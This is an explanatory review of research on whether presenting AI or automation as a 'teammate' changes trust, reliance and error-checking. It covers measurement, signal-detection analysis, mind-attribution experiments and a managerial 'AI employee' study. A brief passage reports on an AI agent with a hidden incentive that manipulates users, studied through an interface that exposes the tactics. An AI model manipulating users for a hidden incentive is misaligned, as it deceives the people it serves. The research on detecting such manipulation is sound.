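# Effects of teammate framing on reliance and trust calibration

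## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

Teammate framing means presenting a machine as a partner, colleague or team member rather than a tool, without changing what it can do. Manufacturers, employers and experimenters all do this. Researchers study its effects as part of trust in automation, a wider field of psychology and engineering that covers when people depend on machines that are useful but sometimes wrong, and whether they do so at the right moments.

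Suppose an airport buys a program that examines X-ray images of bags and flags those that may hold a weapon. A supervisor tells the morning shift that the program is a new detection tool, and tells the evening shift that it is a new member of the team. Both shifts use the same program, with the same error rate. The evening shift might report more trust in it, open more of the bags it flags, or look less carefully at the bags it doesn't flag. They might also do none of this and not take the supervisor's description seriously. The role someone says the machine has is the *role presentation*, and the role the screeners believe it has is the *role perception*; the two can differ. If the evening shift does follow the program more, they may find more weapons or miss more, depending on how good the program is and how good the screeners are without it.

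### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most researchers in the field now use the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, because a baggage screener who could open and search every bag would not need to trust a screening program.

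Reliance is the behaviour of depending on a machine's output. Lee and See, drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, describe it as the last step in a process in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Someone with a low opinion of a machine may also use it anyway because they have too much to do.

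Lee and See group users' beliefs about a machine under three headings: performance (how well it does its job), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The word "teammate" carries no information about performance or process, so if it raises trust, it most likely does so through purpose, by suggesting that the machine is on the user's side. The role itself might also raise trust. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they know nothing about, because the job is backed by education and regulation. A program called a colleague might gain some of that trust without any comparable backing. This is an inference from their account, not something they tested.

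Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly than other research does. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, split the response to a warning system into compliance and reliance, whereas work outside this field usually calls both "reliance". Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert cues, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as no alert comes. An airport screener who opens a flagged bag complies, and one who waves an unflagged bag through relies. The two are separated because false alarms should reduce compliance, while missed weapons should reduce reliance. In an earlier experiment of Meyer's, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adapted to how valid a warning light was, but they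 kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See give real examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and that it is usually unintentional. They also point out that an answer from a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can be partly right. If a user accepts nine correct sentences and one false one, a simple count of acceptances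 would not show that the user relied on the answer both well and badly.

### Calibration, or why more trust is not better trust

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. Whether a rise in trust is good or bad therefore depends on the machine's ability. A friendlier introduction that makes screeners take the airport's program seriously is an improvement if the program is nearly always right and they have been ignoring half of its flags. The same introduction does harm if the program is little better than chance, though the questionnaires might show the same increase in trust in both cases.

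Researchers sometimes infer overtrust from a trust score alone, although a high score may be appropriate for an excellent system. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of simulated flight-path decisions in hazardous weather, treats high totals on a 12-item trust questionnaire as overtrust and low totals as distrust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) states that a direct test of calibration needs independent evidence of how well the system performs. The researchers lacked such evidence, so they asked people whether they thought their own trust matched the system. This is a much weaker test, because someone who trusts a bad system too much will generally believe that the trust is well placed.

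Calibration can also be overall or case by case. A screener may accurately estimate how often the program errs without knowing when it is likely to err. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, *functional specificity* for whether trust attaches to particular functions or modes of the machine rather than to the whole, and *temporal specificity* for whether trust changes with the machine's ability from moment to moment. If the program is good at finding metal and poor at finding explosives, a screener with high functional specificity trusts its results on knives but checks for explosives independently.

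Trust resilience is how strongly trust resists decline when a machine makes errors. It is useful when a screener keeps using a good program after an occasional false alarm, but it is a problem when the screener relies just as much on a program that has started to fail.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers most often measure trust by asking participants to rate how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the agent", before, during or after using it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists problems with this method. Trust can't be observed directly, so every score is an inference. Ratings taken only once or twice can miss changes in trust as people gain experience, and researchers new to the field often write their own questions without checking what they measure. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026),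 many standard questionnaires also mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act, which makes it harder to tell whether a label changes one without the other.

Some researchers record heart rate or brain activity to avoid relying on self-report, but these signals are ambiguous too. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left bodily measures out of a US Army study because the ones suited to aviation track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

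Researchers can instead observe what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with advice from an AI. Two common measures are the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, how often people who initially disagreed with the AI adopt its answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction can also overstate reliance, because people often agree with advice when they would have reached the same answer without it.

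To deal with this, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023. Raees and Papangelis found the pair in about half of the experiments. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people changed their answer when they started out wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. When answers are numbers rather than categories, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of 0.5.

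All of these measures require a first answer, given before the advice arrives, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. In many jobs, people don't record an answer before they get advice. A baggage screener, for example, doesn't write down an opinion of a bag before the system flags it. Having to commit to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) raises this possibility about its own results.

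When experimenters know or plant the machine's mistakes, they can count how many of those mistakes people catch. This is probably the measure closest to what an employer cares about, and it can contradict questionnaire results. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people whose questionnaire answers rated them as prone to complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those rated as less prone caught 18.7%.

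Trust and reliance seem to be only loosely related in practice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. The 2024 experiment on variable reliability found the opposite pattern, in which dependence followed the aid's reliability up or down while trust ratings did not change. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators manage four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that they could switch on or off. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in that particular system predicted how they used it, but the kind of task and how heavy the workload felt did matter.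 Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) holds that trust and reliance do generally rise together, though the strength of the link varies widely. A weak positive link fits nearly all of these findings, but it is a poor basis for inferring what people will do from what they report. A study showing that a label raised trust ratings therefore has not shown that people relied on the machine more.

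### Accepting more advice without telling right from wrong any better

Acceptance has a problem of its own: it mixes two things. People may accept more advice because they have become better at recognising good advice, or because they have become less choosy. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people trying to pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), describes how well a person separates right from wrong advice, independently of how much advice they accept. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, used it to score people who identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The formula is:

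d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing.

In a hypothetical example, an aid suggests which of many possible faults has stopped an engine, and it is right for 80 engines out of 100. The acceptance figures below are invented, and a real label might have no effect or the opposite effect.

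| | Mechanic told it is a tool | Mechanic told it is a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 6 (30%) | 9.4 (47%) |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 70 | 81.4 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.36 |

For the tool, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, a difference of 1.366. For the teammate, the two values are 1.282 and −0.075, a difference of 1.357. This difference measures sensitivity, which is almost the same in both cases. The criterion, the threshold of plausibility above which the mechanic says yes, is lower for the teammate. The mechanic who hears "teammate" therefore accepts more advice, both right and wrong, and wrong acceptances rise from 6 to about 9.

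An overall measure would not detect this, or would even give it a better score. The second mechanic is no better than the other at spotting a bad diagnosis in a given case, but appears almost perfectly calibrated overall because the aid is right 80% of the time and the mechanic accepts 81% of its advice.

Whether the extra acceptance is a mistake depends on what the mechanic would have done otherwise. Suppose that a mechanic who rejects the advice diagnoses the engine from scratch, possibly finding the same fault, and gets a share *p* of those engines right. With the tool introduction, the mechanic accepts 64 correct diagnoses and works out 30 engines alone, for a total of 64 + 30*p* correct diagnoses. With the teammate introduction, the total is 72 + 18.6*p*. The two totals are equal when *p* is 8 ÷ 11.4, or about 70%.

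Calling the aid a "teammate" leads the mechanic to rely on its judgement instead of their own for 11.4 more engines, and the aid is right on about 8 of them. This improves accuracy only if the mechanic would have been right on fewer than 70% of those engines. The label has the same effect on acceptance for a novice and an expert, but it helps the novice and hurts the expert. A novice who would get half of those engines right makes about 81 correct diagnoses with the teammate introduction, up from 79. An expert who would get 90% right makes about 89, down from 91. These figures count all errors equally. If acting on a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than a slow one, the threshold drops below 70%.

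Reliance is also hard to measure when errors are rare. The aid made only 20 errors in 100 cases, so the difference between 30% and 47% is three or four acceptances per mechanic, which is too small to distinguish from chance in one person. Studies of reliance need many participants or many errors, but an aid worth using makes few errors.

### The label, the humanlike cue and the division of work

Experiments on "teammates" differ in what they change, and their results are hard to compare unless one keeps the changes apart.

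The plainest change is to the label. The supervisor says "teammate" instead of "tool", and everything on the screen stays as it was.

Designers can instead give a machine humanlike cues, such as a name, face, voice, pronoun or manner, to make it seem more like a person. This is usually called anthropomorphism, a term that covers both the designer's effort to make a machine seem human and the user's tendency to see it that way. A related idea is mind perception, the attribution of mental states to a machine, which psychologists divide into agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). Designers can use humanlike cues without team framing, and team framing without humanlike cues. For example, they can give a detection program the name Sam and a warm voice but still call it a tool, or they can describe an unnamed grey box as "part of the crew". Kohn and colleagues accordingly list labels,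 faces, voices and etiquette as separate design features.

The division of work can also differ. The program may look at each bag before or after the screener does, and it may either advise the screener or clear bags by itself unless somebody objects. These differences change the machine's part in the outcome and the behaviour that a researcher can observe, even if the machine's abilities are the same. For example, a screener who does nothing has relied on the program if it clears bags by default, but has merely left the bag on the belt if it only advises. If an experiment calls a machine a teammate and also lets it act on its own, researchers cannot attribute the result to the word "teammate".

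Studies that compare an AI with a human partner change who gives the advice, or who people think gives it, whereas a tool and a teammate in the sense used here are both machines and the users know it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, because they thought the experts knew better but found the AI socially easier to turn to. These findings come from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so they are better evidence of why students trusted or relied on each source than of how much they did. They suggest that seeming more like a human colleague could raise trust in an AI and lower its use at the same time, but they don't show what happens when a supervisor calls the AI a colleague.

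Research on automation has gradually adopted team language, even for arrangements that don't look like teams. Lee and See trace part of this to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might govern relations between people and automation as it does those between people, and part to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, whose work in the 1990s showed people responding socially to computers. By 2004 Lee and See were writing about "partnerships" between people and automation, with autopilots and ship navigation among their examples. Kohn and colleagues open their 2021 review with a human teammate and a machine teammate, but restrict it to single operators supervising an aid, which they contrast with teams where people and machines have distinct roles and depend on each other's work. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*,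 want to separate older, mechanical automation from newer systems that can act as a "collaborative coworker". But they define an automated coworker as a machine doing a job that a person used to do by hand, which would also cover the automatic flour mill of 1785, their example of the first automation of work. In a paper about the danger of relying too much on language models, Ibrahim and colleagues call the models "thought partners".

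## What does the word change in people's beliefs about the machine?

If the airport's evening shift trusts the screening program more after hearing the word "teammate", the screeners must have inferred something from it. They might infer that the program has a mind, and so understands what a weapon is and can decide that a bag looks wrong. They might infer that it shares their goals or their fate, so that a missed weapon counts against the program as well as against them. Or they might just take it to be well-meaning. (The word could also change how error-prone or how transparent the program seems.)

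Each of these explanations requires the word to change a belief, and that belief to change trust or reliance. An experimenter can test the first step by giving different people different words. The second step is much harder to show because experimenters can't assign beliefs at random.

### Attributed minds

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults who knew little about AI to watch one of three short videos about large language models, or no video. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video showed everyday uses and gave tips on wording requests. The companion video presented models as social partners. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions,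 remembering things and feeling tired.

The five-minute companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive capacities (an average of 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional capacities (2.15, against 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities, of 40, that the video had mentioned. The machine and tool videos had no such effect, and ratings of bodily capacities stayed close to 1 in every group. Even the companion group mostly doubted that language models have feelings, since 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale.

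Trust moved the other way, with the tool group averaging 4.77 and the companion group 4.31 on a single question about trust in what language models produce. The other two groups fell in between. The companion group should have scored highest if seeing a mind in a machine led directly to trusting it.

These results are limited evidence of what the word "teammate" does. The tool video taught people how to get better results, and its viewers were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted. That advice, rather than the word "tool", may have raised their trust. The companion video went well beyond a label by presenting the model as humanlike, with a mind and good intentions. It drew the model as a robot instead of a box, called language models "social and intelligent beings", and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who "truly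 cares about you". A companion is also someone to confide in, whereas a teammate has a job to do, so people may expect a teammate to be competent in a way they don't expect of a companion.

Nine months later the same researchers looked at behaviour. A new group of 604 people watched the videos, or no video, and answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half contradicted themselves, and these were spread evenly over the right and wrong answers. The companion video again raised attributed capacities, but it made almost no difference to how often people's answers matched Theta's:

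| Video | Answers matching Theta's |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

One difference was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines may encourage healthy scepticism. It may, but in this experiment self-contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so rejecting them could not make anyone more accurate. The experiment also measured reliance by how often participants agreed with Theta, with no initial answer of their own to compare against. They agreed more often when Theta was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because the wrong answers fitted what they already believed, so some of the apparent reliance on Theta was people giving their own opinion.

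### Intelligence and experience pull in different directions

Attributed agency, which several of these researchers call intelligence or cognition, does not seem to relate to reliance in the same way as attributed experience. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier. It was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' first answers.

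Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states, half about intelligence (memory, planning, knowing) and half about experience (happiness, fear, guilt). Intelligence averaged 59 and experience 12. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched to it 58% of the time. They switched more often if they attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, which was a strong relationship, and less often if they attributed more experience to it, which was weaker but still supported by the statistical analysis.

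Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs that a machine is reliable, and may take emotions as signs that it is volatile or biased. That is plausible for questions about populations, but as they point out, it might not hold for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem like a qualification.

The relationship between believing ChatGPT is conscious and trusting it depends on how trust is measured. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25), but they did not take more of that advice. The correlation with switching was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one.

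Two other sets of results are partly consistent with this. In the Theta experiment, people who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacity to them had no detectable link with agreement. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a 2026 paper on how people perceive chatbots, separates two kinds of empathy. A chatbot's apparent ability to infer what the user was thinking predicted every outcome measured, but how much it seemed to share the user's emotions predicted only outcomes like similarity and closeness.

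The companion video raised attributions of both intelligence and experience by about half a point each. If the associations in the ChatGPT experiment are causal, attributing more intelligence to the machine would make people take more of its advice, and attributing more experience to it would make them take less. The two effects could nearly cancel out even if the label had changed how people saw the machine a good deal. An experiment that finds no effect of "teammate" on reliance therefore hasn't shown that people ignored the word.

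A designer who wanted the gain without the loss would need a word that suggests only intelligence, which may be hard to find. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four randomized experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as having one of these traits made people see more of the other in it. The autonomous description also made AI seem more threatening. Trust was not among the main outcomes, but people may not want to depend on a machine that seems to govern itself.

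Cancellation is one possible reason the companion video left agreement with Theta unchanged. Another is that the effect was too small to detect. In that experiment, each extra point of attributed cognitive capacity was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Even if that link is entirely causal, the half point that the companion video added would raise agreement from about 75.5% to 77%. The margin of error for each group was around five percentage points, so the experiment had little chance of detecting that change.

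All of the evidence linking reliance to the belief that a machine has a mind is correlational, so other factors could explain it. Someone enthusiastic about technology might both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and take its advice. People who often used social AI applications such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so traits common among companion app users may explain some of the pattern. Reverse causation looks less likely, at least within the experiment, because ratings were much the same whether people gave them before or after receiving the advice, and did not depend on how accurate the advice had been.

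None of this amounts to better calibration either. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment were right 62.7% of the time before the advice and 63.1% after it. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent deferred to it more often, even though it did no better than they did. A belief about the machine as a whole doesn't help a person tell good advice from bad, so it should probably lower the criterion for accepting advice without changing sensitivity. The experiment did not test this.

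### Shared goals and shared fate

People may need to see a mind in a machine before they see it as a teammate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires on the subject, treats teaming as the sense that both partners are contributing to goals they have agreed on. On this account, people are unlikely to have that sense unless they think the AI pursues goals and makes decisions, rather than just producing output. An experiment from 1996 suggests that much less may be enough for people to see a machine as a teammate.

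In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert, exchange views with a computer, and then make a final ranking. The researchers told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. In every condition, the computer's ranking differed from the student's by the same formula, and its comments were identical. Students who expected a shared evaluation moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's, felt more like part of a team and rated its information as better. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these. The shared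 evaluation shifted conformity by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and the name by roughly 0.1. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation more often than not, although Nass and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the name.

This result is evidence against expecting much from the word alone, because "blue team" is about as close as an experiment can get to a bare team label. The shared evaluation, like the label, was only something the experimenters told the students. It changed the students' situation but nothing about the computer. Someone who will be graded together with a partner has a reason to avoid open disagreement, whatever they think of the partner's judgement. The students may have conformed because they felt part of a team or because they were being prudent. The experiment cannot show whether conforming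 was wise, because the computer's ranking was a reshuffled version of the student's own and contained no expertise.

At work, a machine called a teammate would often not share its human colleagues' fate. A supervisor can call the screening program a member of the team, but if a weapon gets through, the inquiry will interview the human screener. Researchers have not settled what sharing a fate with a machine would involve. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reports that definitions of human-AI teams stress interdependence, but that the literature has not discussed what interdependence means in practice or whether the type matters. For some of the experiments the paper analyses, it is hard to explain how the supposed teammate is more than a tool.

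### Good intentions

A user can take the word "teammate" to mean that a machine is on their side without believing that it is clever or has anything to lose. Lee and See's account would predict this inference, since it concerns the machine's purpose. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, ran a randomized experiment in which 270 Reddit users saw an embedded AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. After accounting for how intelligent users thought the assistant was, they found that users who saw it as more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably more able or more honest, which fits Lee and See's account. This finding is correlational, because the experiment varied what the assistant displayed and not how humanlike people thought it was.

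Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues directly manipulated people's beliefs about a chatbot's intentions. In their experiment, described in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

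People were much more likely to believe that the chatbot was caring than that it was manipulative. Of those told that it cared, 88% believed it, and 79% of the neutral group believed that it had no motives. Only 44% of those warned about manipulation believed the warning, according to MIT News; Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives the figure as 24%. Participants told that the chatbot was caring also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the other groups did. The researchers did not count how often anyone followed the chatbot's advice. Seeming to care is also almost part of a mental-health chatbot's job, so the result may not carry over to a program that detects knives.

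The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, so the difference between the two groups grew as the conversations went on. Scientific American reports that this did not happen with ELIZA. The effect complicates attempts to change only a machine's label. Calling an X-ray program a teammate cannot alter its output, but a language model responds to its user's tone, so a user told it is a teammate may get somewhat different answers from one told it is a tool.

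*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an October 2026 paper, describes an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive. Users who saw the tactics rated the agent's intentions 0.84 standard deviations lower than users who did not, and its reliability 0.78 lower. Their intended reliance on its advice was 0.52 lower. Because both ratings fell, the change in intended reliance can't be attributed to perceived intentions alone. Beliefs about the agent changed more than intended reliance did, and intended reliance can itself differ from what people actually do.

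Whether it makes sense to trust a machine because it seems well-meaning depends on what could go wrong. If a shopping assistant earns commission on what it recommends, it matters whose interests it serves. The baggage program has no such conflict of interest, and its mistakes come from blurred images and unfamiliar objects. Thinking of it as "on our side" doesn't help a screener judge how well it handles either.

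### Which links rest on randomized evidence

Randomized experiments provide evidence that descriptions change beliefs about a machine's mind and intentions. The chatbot experiment also provides randomized evidence on ratings of trustworthiness, but not on advice-taking. Its comparisons between people who believed the chatbot was caring and people who believed it was manipulative are correlational, because participants were not randomly assigned those beliefs. The evidence linking an attributed mind to reliance is also correlational. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how the roles of teammate, support and tool affect acceptance of an AI through attributed agency and experience. It has the same limitation, because researchers can assign the role but only measure the belief. A 1996 experiment with 56 students provides randomized evidence that shared fate affects behaviour, but the researchers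 detected no effect of the team name.

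## Does the label change how carefully people check the machine's work?

A label could change how closely people check a machine's output without changing their trust ratings. People usually see what they make with a tool as their own work, but see what a colleague gives them as partly the colleague's. If calling software a "colleague" leads people to see its output the same way, they may check it less carefully because the mistakes no longer feel like their own.

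Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute, a research arm of the Boston Consulting Group, tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They gave managers identical documents with planted errors and varied only who was said to have drafted them.

### Identical drafts, three supposed authors

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About a week later they invited the same people to review five documents in 20 minutes. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, described as "your AI employee", which reported to them and appeared on the department's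 organizational chart. The third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position. 857 people took part in the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

The researchers scored each review using F1, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors) and recall (the share of the planted errors that the manager flags).

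F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the documents hold 20 planted errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them real errors, precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, and one who flagged only a single obvious error would have perfect precision but very low recall. Both would get a low F1. In the tool group, precision averaged about 0.70 and recall 0.41, so these managers missed more than half of the errors on average, even when they thought of the drafts as their own work.

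Wiles and colleagues also asked the managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. When the request was free, nearly everyone said yes. The researchers had expected this, so they had also prepared a version with tickets towards a payout at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. In this version, 46% of the tool group asked for the review. Wiles and colleagues call it the costly version, although a typical manager, who caught about 41% of the errors, would have gained three tickets by asking.

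Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders.

Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Average F1 was 0.003 lower for ALEX-3's drafts than for the tool's. The published standard error gives a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.03, so an average drop of more than 0.04, or 8% of the tool group's score, is unlikely. The estimate for requests for review is less precise. They rose by 2 points, with an interval from −6 to +11. About a quarter of the tool group later misidentified who had drafted the documents, which would somewhat weaken the contrast between the groups.

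Reading about ALEX-3 raised the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%, but the label didn't change how well they checked the AI's work.

### Firms that already put AI agents on the chart

In the first survey, 23% of the managers said their company lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The label did seem to matter among these managers. The table shows the effect of the AI employee label compared with the AI tool label, with the tool group's average in brackets.

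| | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.003 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Requests for costly review | +2 points (46%) | −3 points (45%) | +22 points (50%) |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | −1 point (59%) | +1 point (62%) | −9 points (51%) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3 points (14%) | +2 points (12%) | +8 points (19%) |

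Wiles and colleagues had expected the label to work mainly where it was credible. In most firms, managers can ignore "AI employee" as just talk, but in a firm that gives its agents titles and a place on the organization chart, the phrase refers to something managers already deal with.

Recall and precision both fell in these firms, each by between 0.07 and 0.08. If the managers had only become more reluctant to flag passages, recall should have fallen while precision rose, because they would have kept the flags they were surest of. A fall in both looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change in how readily people object. The precision result is less certain than the recall result, and computing d′ would require knowing how many error-free passages the managers could have flagged.

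Accounts for a wider audience have often left out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, says that managers in general identified 18% fewer errors. So does O’Donnell's article for MIT Technology Review, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026). Most managers in the experiment showed no such effect. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly describes the overall differences as statistically insignificant. The 16% in other accounts is the fall in F1 (0.069 out of 0.44), not in the number of errors identified. Recall is closer to measuring that number, and it fell by 0.07 from 0.37, or about 19%.

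### How far to believe the subgroup

Wiles and colleagues do not report how many managers with AI agents on the chart saw each label. If the 23% from the survey also held among the 813, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 62 per label. On that estimate, the 22-point rise in requests for review represents about 14 people. The number with an F1 score would be smaller still, because 100 of the 813 managers have none.

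The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% and make it easier for an effect to clear zero. The standard errors allow a stricter test of whether the label worked differently in the two kinds of firm:

- The change in F1 was 0.084 worse in firms with AI agents on the chart, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16.
- The change in requests for review was 25 points higher, with an interval from 8 to 42.
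- The change in accountability assigned to oneself was about 10 points lower, with an interval that runs from 20 points lower to slightly above zero.

The result for review requests is therefore the most solid of the three. The F1 result has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence given that the researchers tested several outcomes and divided the managers in several ways, including by daily AI use, industry and company size.

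A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers committed to it before they saw the data. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment in January 2026, with a plan for about 260 managers per label. The public entry lists error detection, escalation, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI, but not organizational charts or accountability. The registry restricts access to the full analysis plan, which may cover both, and Wiles and colleagues describe accountability as a pre-registered outcome. They call the comparison by chart their primary test of whether the effect varies between managers, but don't say they registered it. At least the managers answered the question about charts before the experiment began, so the labels can't have influenced who was in the subgroup.

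(The registration also settles a question of dates. The March 2026 draft puts the fieldwork in January 2025, but the university's ethics board approved the study in December 2025, so the year in the draft is almost certainly a slip.)

Within the subgroup, the label was randomly assigned, so it could have caused the difference there. But firms were not randomly assigned to put AI agents on their charts, so the experiment can't establish that the chart is why these managers responded and others didn't. Their firms were larger, with 31% employing more than 10,000 people against 17% of the others, and the managers tended to be less senior and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in technology or working for a firm with over 1,000 employees produced the same pattern, and none did. They did not report a similar check for seniority.

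Managers who reported AI agents on the organization chart were more likely than other managers to say that their organization presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and that it dissuades people from using AI (18% against 9%). Large companies can send mixed messages, which might explain these answers. But some of these managers may have been inclined to tick boxes, in which case the subgroup partly reflects hasty responding rather than experience with AI employees.

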